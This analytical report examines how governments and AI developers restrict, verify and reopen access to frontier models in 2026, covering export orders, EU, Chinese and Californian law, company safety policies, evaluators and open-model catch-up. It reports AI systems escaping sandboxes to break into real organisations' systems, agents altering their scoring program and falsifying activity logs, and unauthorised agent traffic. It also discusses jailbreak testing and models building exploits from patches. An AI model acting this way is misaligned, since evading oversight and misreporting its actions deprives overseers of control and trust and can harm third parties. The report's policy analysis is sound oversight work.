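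The request avoided a worldwide shutdown, and OpenAI could offer the model more widely a few weeks later. But a request gives a company less protection than an order because there is no legal decision to challenge. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models, so it had good reason to agree even if the law did not require it. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated 3 August, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other senators asked what legal authority the administration relied on when it sought changes to a model under the threat of export controls, and how it recorded those changes.

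### Powers in the European Union, New York and China

The European Union and China both have procedures for keeping a model off the market. The European Commission can act against a model that is already available, whereas Chinese regulators check a service before the public can use it.

| | US order of 12 June | EU market restriction | Chinese registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Article 93 of the AI Act | Interim measures on generative AI services, 2023 |
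| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A breach of the Act or a serious risk across the EU | A planned public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Decider | Commerce secretary | European Commission, supported by its AI Office | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Procedure | Private letter with immediate effect | Investigation, then a hearing | Security assessment and filing before launch |
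| Way out for the developer | A licence or a new letter | Compliance, safeguards or binding commitments | Correct the faults and apply again |
| Appeal | A narrow challenge in US courts | The EU's courts | Administrative review or a lawsuit |

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A case would normally go through these steps:

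1. The AI Office asks the provider for documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself. It must consult a board of member states' representatives first, and it can demand access through an API or to the source code.
3. The office may open a structured dialogue. If the provider offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
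4. The Commission tells the provider what it intends to do and why, and normally gives it at least ten working days to respond.
5. The Commission requires the restriction. A provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act makes the dialogue optional and does not expressly require an evaluation before a restriction. The Commission must still find the restriction necessary and appropriate, give its grounds and hear the provider, though it can shorten or skip the hearing in an emergency. Even this minimum is more than Anthropic received on 12 June. The weakness is that a full investigation could take longer than attackers need to exploit a newly discovered jailbreak.

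An EU restriction would also be easier to carry out than the US order, which depends on users' nationality. It would apply to a market, and ISACA, an association of technology auditors, observes that blocking a place is technically simpler than blocking a nationality. Some users would get round the restriction by disguising their location, but the provider could keep serving users outside the EU.

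New York's RAISE Act no longer forbids any deployment. The bill the state legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the final amendments removed that ban. From January 2027 the law instead requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they do not. A developer could release a dangerous model without breaking the Act, provided it made the required disclosures and followed its own framework.

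China comes closest to requiring permission for every public release. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the mainland public must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, which in practice will not let the service launch until it is satisfied. A company that builds its product on a registered model faces a lighter local procedure. The assessment mostly covers illegal and politically unacceptable content. A 2024 technical standard sets a minimum refusal rate of 95% on test questions that a model should refuse. Meeting that threshold is poor evidence about whether the model can break into a power grid. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they do little about the dangers of internal deployment.

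Most other countries would struggle to use any of these approaches. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting what AI systems may do and controlling deployment.

### What a denial needs

On the day it received the order, Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives, from both parties, raised similar concerns in the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which put twelve questions to Lutnick about the order's legal basis, its evidence and the conditions for lifting it.

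Published criteria would let a developer know before launch whether its model is likely to face a ban. The senators wanted the administration to distinguish isolated jailbreaks and repairable faults from capabilities that create unacceptable risk. Anthropic and several Glasswing partners have begun drafting a scale that could help with this. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
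- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily people can find out about it.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point, because weaker public models could do the same work. A regulator could start from these four questions, but it should not leave companies to write the scale alone, because they would gain from a lenient one.

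The US government has moved slowly in this direction. On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary testing framework required by Executive Order 14409, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had apparently still not published the framework by 9 October, when the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no established criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

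Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train models to do well on published test questions and attackers could learn what the government most fears. The administration could keep the questions secret and still publish which capabilities it tests for, who decides, and what happens after a model crosses the threshold. For export controls, Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could list the technical features that concern it in an existing temporary category for new technologies. The same rule would then apply to every developer with a comparable model.

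Someone other than the decision-maker should check the evidence. Under the executive order, the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already do classified work, and because their outside work is restricted, they do not depend on AI developers for money. But they depend on the government, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. The developer also needs to see enough of the evidence to respond to it. If Anthropic had received the Amazon report with the order, it could have started comparing Fable with other models that evening.

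An emergency order should expire unless the authority renews it with reasons. A limit of, say, seven days would give officials time to investigate a jailbreak and require them to state what they had found. The letter of 12 June put the burden on Anthropic to get the ban lifted and set no deadline for the government. A time limit would also make appeals more useful, because each renewal would give a court a reasoned decision to review while the restriction was still in force. Judges can read classified evidence in private if necessary.

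Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises the lack of proportionate remedies between inaction and a shutdown. In Fable's case, Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to block all requests about software vulnerabilities during its investigation and leave the model available for other work. This would have hurt defenders who used Fable for security but spared most customers. A complete suspension would still be necessary if the model's own behaviour were the danger, or if a universal jailbreak had made all its safeguards useless.

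Finally, the authority should forbid only what the developer can identify. Before issuing an order, officials could ask the developer whether it can enforce restrictions that day by feature, location, account type or organisation. A rule based on nationality would need weeks of notice and an agreed standard for checking identity, including for customers who reach the model through other companies' products. If officials cannot wait that long, they should recognise that their order would shut the model down worldwide, and justify it on that basis.

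## What holds a developer to its own restrictions

A developer that ignored a government order would risk penalties, but it can undo its own restrictions by openly changing its policy or quietly breaking it. Anyone can read a changed policy, but outsiders would probably learn of a quiet breach only from an inspector, an employee, a lawsuit or an accident.

Even the developer may not notice unauthorised activity by its own models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), a paper on who controls AI companies' decisions, recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken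 into real organisations' systems.

### The escape clauses

In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. The July version contains a narrower duty to delay, which applies when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. Two conditions must hold:

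- Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace, probably because of automated research.
- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model.

Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic judges all of this itself, and it will rarely have a significant lead while several companies release comparable models within months of each other. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but nobody could enforce that.

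Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

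The argument has some force, because one company's pause would not stop the others. But every developer can use it, and if they all do, nobody pauses even when all would prefer to. Anthropic has put some conditions on its own use of the argument. If comparisons with rivals play a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. When Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, it must also explain how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

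Critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The post also concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its pledge was binding. thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic's right to revise the policy is a good defence against the charge of breach, but it means that the old pledge offered little protection once it became hard to keep.

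OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. It may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must also meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

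OpenAI argues that a rival's unsafe release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the clearer risk categories in OpenAI's revised framework, while others had concerns. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk.

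OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Anthropic's because it depends on a rival's release, which others can usually see, and requires an announcement. But the third condition is weak when the rival has almost no safeguards. The first condition is the main protection, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

A developer can also fall short of its policy without using an escape clause. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the update was still under way on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, apparently before the updated framework was public. This did not clearly violate the policy, since OpenAI had only said what it expected to do. Outsiders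 could spot the gap only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the announcement.

### Published frameworks and legal penalties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turns some company promises into legal duties. Companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

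Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law does not provide for routine inspections, so the state mostly depends on what companies and their staff tell it.

The fine alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose a company could earn $20 million by breaking its access rules for a month, with a 10% chance of one maximum fine. Its expected fine would be $100,000. Bad publicity and lawsuits could cost far more. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported.

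The law also applies only to what the company puts in its legal framework. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework goes beyond current legal requirements, and if the company broke a stricter rule that appears only there, it would not necessarily violate SB 53. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53's specific thresholds in separate compliance documents.

Under its legal framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. It also runs models in sandboxes, with outgoing connections limited by default. However, its risk assessments mainly cover models it has deployed externally. They cover internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model will evade oversight.

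SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. A company could be liable if it claimed to have quarantined a dangerous model while its engineers were using it every day.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model the code covers. They generally need independent evaluators to test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. OpenAI says it will consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

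The AI Office can also investigate under the AI Act. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the Act's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. This gives the EU much more power than California over a developer that breaks the access rules for a model it sells in Europe. The EU has less power over refused and quarantined models, because the Act generally does not treat purely internal use as placing a model on the market.

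Illinois's SB 315 will require annual safety audits from 2028. These audits should make regulators less dependent on the developer's own account, as long as auditors can choose which records to examine. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that California enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors. This process should help keep out firms that lack the skill to assess a frontier model.

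An audit can still miss a breach. Suppose a closed access class has 1,000 accounts, of which ten belong to people the developer should not have admitted. An auditor who checks 50 accounts at random has only about a 40% chance of finding any of the ten. Checking 200 raises the chance to about 89%. If audits are annual, a breach just after one audit could also go unnoticed for a year. Because auditors do not punish the breaches they find, their reports matter most when a regulator or court acts on them.

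### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can see much more than outsiders can learn from a published framework. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The four organisations that OpenAI engaged in November have separate tasks in the first phase.

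| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss and how to improve them |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

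The evaluators receive what each assessment needs, which can include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. thezvi reports that Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a bad finding completely, but readers may learn only that something is missing.

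These assessments would probably reveal more about a broken quarantine than about a broken access rule, because they concentrate on models in training and internal use. None is mainly about whether OpenAI admits the right customers. The evaluators can publish their findings, but no published term lets them stop a release or punish the company.

Anthropic's policy addresses compliance more directly by committing the company to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review will not judge whether the company's decisions were good. The policy also requires an outside review of any risk report that covers a model above Anthropic's threshold for automated research and omits information important to judging the risk. Those reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their incentives should make them likely to be candid.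 They can publish their criticisms, but not confidential information.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think embedded evaluators are a good step but fall well short of bank supervisors, whom Anthropic has cited as a model. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or force the bank to raise capital. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying AI supervisors from a pooled fund and letting them halt a short list of actions, including the release of a model above a stated capability level.

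Most of these powers could start in a contract, but a company facing an expensive stop might leave the contract or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that lasting supervision will need legislation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader than the evaluators' agreements but has less force than any of the laws. President Trump and six companies signed the one-page document on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding".

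On 3 December, officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX and set dates for putting it into practice, according to Reuters.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
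| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they do not show whether the controls work, because a company could hire an auditor on time and give it little access. The White House statement, as reported, sets no minimum access for auditors, no requirement to publish their findings and no penalty for missing a date. OpenAI has at least tied its four evaluators to the Accord, so their reports will give outsiders something more definite to judge.

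The signatories also plan to meet regularly and set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A joint rule against releasing certain models could attract the same complaint. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the rule into law. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation.

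### Staff who report and the Federal Trade Commission

An employee may be the first to notice that a colleague has used a quarantined model for ordinary work. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The company must investigate, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

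Staff need information to recognise a breach. Anthropic promises to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have ordinary clearance. Any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about a possible violation. They can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. These rules are useful only if employees trust the people who receive their concerns.

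SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But an engineer without those responsibilities who notices a breach may not be covered by SB 53 and have to rely on general employment law.

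The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can instead act under US consumer protection law, which it enforces. Baker Botts reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The firm expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. Investigators could then compare what a company told the public with what its staff wrote privately.

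The FTC could treat a false claim about a restriction as deceptive if the claim mattered to customers. A company that sold access "only to vetted defenders" while admitting anyone who paid would be an obvious target. A first case usually leads to an order to change the practice, with civil penalties if the company later violates it. This approach works poorly against vague policies, because a company that promises only to "consider" a pause has said little that could turn out to be false. Strict enforcement may therefore encourage companies to promise less.

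### What would prove that a restriction held

Each restriction requires different evidence, and much of it is in the developer's hands.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer did not release the model | Records of every copy and every model built from it, plus server logs that show only staff use | Staff, or an auditor with access to internal servers | A slightly retrained version released under another name |
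| Only the admitted class used it | A match between every session and an approved user, with no unexplained use left over | An auditor, or the AI Office for a model sold in the EU | A thief or colleague using an approved account |
| It stayed isolated | Network logs the model cannot alter, records of everything that left, and failed escape attempts by independent testers | Embedded evaluators with access to the research systems | A connection that nobody monitors |

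To prove that it did not release a model, a developer has to define what counts as the same model. OpenAI could release a successor built on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model without breaking its refusal if the later training fixes the bad behaviour. Outsiders would need the training history and test results to distinguish such a successor from the refused model with slight changes and a new name. The records should therefore link each released model to the versions it came from.

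For a closed class, an auditor can compare total use with approved use. If the servers produced 500 billion tokens in a month and approved users account for 498 billion, the developer has to explain the other 2 billion, which might come from routine tests or unvetted customers. Records that match sessions to approved accounts are weaker evidence, because they identify the account but not necessarily the person using it.

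Quarantine is the hardest restriction to verify because the model may interfere with the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in July OpenAI's agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs. A separate system must therefore record what the model does. Even complete logs cover only the connections that someone thought to monitor, so independent testers should also look for unmonitored ones.

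### Public decision registers

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that would record every important decision before anyone acts on it. Each entry would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or reverse it, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the full entry. The public would see a summary that named the decision's owner and said whether anyone had challenged the decision and how it turned out. The supervisor would keep challengers' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely.

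The paper also proposes that every AI agent have a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. That rule would suit quarantine well, because a researcher who wanted to keep using an isolated model would have to renew its entry, and a study could not continue just because everyone had forgotten to end it.

A register would have shown which executive decided to refuse the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and whether others at OpenAI had objected. It would not by itself have resolved Fazl Barez's complaint that OpenAI had not defined the standard the model failed, because the public summary leaves out the evidence and the supervisor who would read that evidence does not yet exist. A separate part of the proposal would help more. It would have developers publish in advance what they must complete before the next major step, so readers could compare a later release with that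 rule.

A dishonest company could leave a decision out of the register or record a challenge that came too late to matter. Outsiders might never know, but an employee could compare the entries with what happened. If the register listed a model as quarantined, any engineer who saw it writing production code would have a specific breach to report. Registers and protection for staff who report breaches therefore work better together than alone.

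Naming decision-makers could also make them too cautious. An executive who approves a harmful release will be publicly blamed for it, while one who withholds a useful model may face little public blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that people may choose whatever is easiest to defend. They propose judging decisions by the quality of the process rather than the outcome, which should reduce the problem if reviewers can ignore what happened later. Reviews should also cover refusals to release a model, including what the public lost as a result.

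The evidence for registers comes mainly from older institutions such as bank supervision and aviation, not from trials in AI companies. The four authors, three of whom disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, accept that neither the theory nor the analogies prove the plan will work. They ask developers to start alone by publishing a register and a list of who holds each power. Such a list would help settle basic disputes, such as whether OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which the *Financial Times* reported in August and OpenAI denied, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

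A voluntary register would give outsiders little power at first. A developer could strengthen it by including it in its legal framework under SB 53. If the developer then failed to keep the register, it would be violating its framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. OpenAI or Anthropic could also let outside reviewers read the full entries now, without waiting for a permanent supervisor. If a company refused both steps and published only flattering summaries, readers would have good reason to treat its register as public relations.

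## Reopening access: timing, rivals and the cost to those left out

A developer that sticks to its own restriction still has to decide when to lift it. Five kinds of change can justify wider access, but each can be misleading.

| What ends the restriction | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New safeguards | Anthropic released Fable 5 behind new classifiers | The developer judges its own safeguards |
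| New evidence about the model | OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after finding no strong evidence of misuse | Misuse may have gone unnoticed |
| Defenders' preparation | Glasswing partners repaired their software before attackers had a similar model | Many users may not have installed the repairs |
| A fixed date | Z.ai, a Chinese developer, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks | The date arrives even if the tests are worrying |
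| A rival's release of the same ability | OpenAI's policy lets it lower its safeguards in some such cases | The rival's model may be weaker or better protected |

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it did not plan to ever release that model to everyone. It hoped to offer later models of the same class once it had safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", according to the announcement, as quoted by Willison. The condition did not include a test for whether the safeguards worked well enough.

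Anthropic first tried its new safeguards on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that it released on 16 April. The safeguards automatically blocked requests that suggested prohibited or high-risk cyber uses. During training, Anthropic also experimented with reducing the model's skill at cyberattack more than its other abilities. A trial like this can show how often safeguards interrupt legitimate work. It provides weaker evidence of how well they stop determined attackers, who had less to gain from breaking them on a less dangerous model.

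On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough. A week earlier, it had written that it had "yet to develop" such safeguards, though they were presumably in late testing by then. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a public launch.

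Anthropic published several results in support of the release:

- Its classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, though nobody tried to evade the classifiers in this test.
- An outside partner sent harmful single requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.
- Outsiders in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request, and found none.
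- Britain's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first round of testing.

The bounty result offers limited reassurance. If testers would find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, a thousand hours without one shows, with 95% confidence, only that finding one takes more than about 333 hours on average. A hundred attackers could put in that much work in an afternoon. The speed of AISI's progress is also a warning.

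Anthropic aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreaks take enough time and effort that its monitoring would catch them before attackers could use them at scale. It did not claim that nobody would ever find one. The classifiers and their test results were a real change since April, but Anthropic itself judged them "robust enough", and the launch announcement gives no pass mark for checking that judgement. The government suspended the model three days later over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic added another classifier before the model returned.

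### A shorter wait and a fixed date

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a limited launch on 26 June, at the US administration's request, and launched it publicly 13 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI had already made its main claim about the model's safety before the limited launch. The administration's willingness to accept a wider launch is probably what changed, perhaps because of further tests.

The difference between 63 days and 13 is weak evidence of which company was more careful, because Anthropic was waiting for safeguards it considered necessary, while OpenAI was waiting mainly for the government.

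On 14 August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cyberattack.

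A fixed date lets everyone plan for it and prevents the developer from quietly turning a short delay into a permanent one. But defenders can repair very little in two weeks, and any refusal training Z.ai added would have been easy to remove once the weights were public. The delay would have been more useful if Z.ai had also named a test result that would extend it.

### How quickly open models catch up

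A restriction protects people only from abilities that attackers cannot get elsewhere. But if a rival offers the same ability through a service with good safeguards, much of the protection remains. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. OpenAI could still monitor its users and block harmful requests, though.

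Open weights undermine a restriction far more, because their developer has no such control. Once an open model matches a restricted one, keeping the restricted model closed prevents little extra harm but still disadvantages the people shut out.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, estimates that open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combined many benchmarks into a single score and then worked through the period day by day:

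1. It took the best open model available on that day.
2. It found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better.
3. It counted the time since that date, and averaged the results.

To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these samples. This standard is generous, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright.

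Even six months could be too short an estimate of how far open models lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers also sometimes withhold their best models, and Epoch leaves out models without enough public results, so its estimate can miss part of the lead that gating is meant to protect.

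AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked only at cyberattacks and found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

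AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind, and its simulations lacked active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. More importantly, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before the jump in April. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview.

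In June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that powerful attack abilities could no longer be kept from malicious users. This was premature as an argument against restricting Mythos, because CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattack than the strongest closed US models.

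GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in August but apparently did not close it. In October, a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability. That makes the August model comparable to closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's cyber lead therefore probably lasted longer than the four-month average.

Developers cannot count on such a long lead next time. *GLM-5.3*, the model's public page, says that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that its cyber ability developed faster than Z.ai expected during later training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploiting flaws, so an open developer can do a lot of catching up without paying for a new base model.

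### Whether four months is enough

Suppose a developer gives defenders its model on the day it is announced, and an open model catches up four months (about 17 weeks) later. Defenders need six weeks to find the flaws in their software and ten weeks to ship and install the repairs. They finish in 16 weeks, with about a week to spare. One difficult repair or a slow group of customers would use up that week.

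Defenders who get access later have less time for repairs. Anthropic gave access to its second group of Glasswing partners on 2 June, eight weeks after the first. The table applies the same invented repair times to both groups and uses the low and high ends of AISI's range for the lead.

| Group | Lead over open models | Weeks left when the group gets access | Weeks needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
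| First partners, 7 April | 4 months | 17 | 16 | 1 week |
| Second group, 2 June | 4 months | 9 | 16 | 7 weeks too few |
| First partners, 7 April | 7 months | 30 | 16 | 14 weeks |
| Second group, 2 June | 7 months | 22 | 16 | 6 weeks |

If a developer has only a short lead over its rivals, admitting the second group eight weeks earlier would help that group more than extending the restriction would, because the developer cannot make its rivals wait.

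The best public evidence of fast repair comes from Mozilla. It fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) attributes the increase both to more capable models and to Mozilla's own better techniques for directing the models and filtering their reports.

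There is much less evidence for the programme as a whole. Anthropic's June announcement of more than 10,000 serious flaws does not include the number repaired, so outsiders cannot calculate what share its partners had fixed when Fable 5 came out a week later. Anthropic relied on the safeguards to justify that release, not on a claim that defenders were ready.

Counting repairs would not be enough anyway, because a published repair helps attackers until users install it. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, which used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them without human help. It also produced eight full exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, even though the source code is not public. Anthropic's public models could build some too when the company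 turned off their safeguards.

Open models can now do this as well. Another Epoch study, published on 29 October, found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox repairs into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks would have needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly, but the repairs were already visible in Firefox's public code.

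A campaign that finds and fixes thousands of flaws therefore also gives attackers thousands of clues. It still makes software safer for people who update promptly, but a developer that wants to know whether defenders are ready needs to measure how many users have installed the fixes. Glasswing partners that distribute automatic updates could report what share of their users had installed a fix after 30 and 60 days. The software developer who writes as jyn reached a similar view in September in *a year to fix security*, arguing that frontier models can find and fix flaws quickly and that the hard part is getting the fixes to users.

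### The cost to those left out

By June, Glasswing had roughly 200 members. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand of them.

Small firms benefit when a large vendor repairs its product, but many have nobody whose job is to install updates quickly. Even with access, they would find it hard to do what Mozilla did. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla advises other teams that they may need to put everything else aside to deal with the flaws, which a company with two programmers cannot do for long.

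Volunteers who maintain open-source software face a related problem. By April, AI tools had already made good security reports much more common. Willison reported that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on them. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and in August added a $35 million fund of credits for its models. The credits can pay for scanning and drafting patches, but maintainers still have to find time to check the patches.

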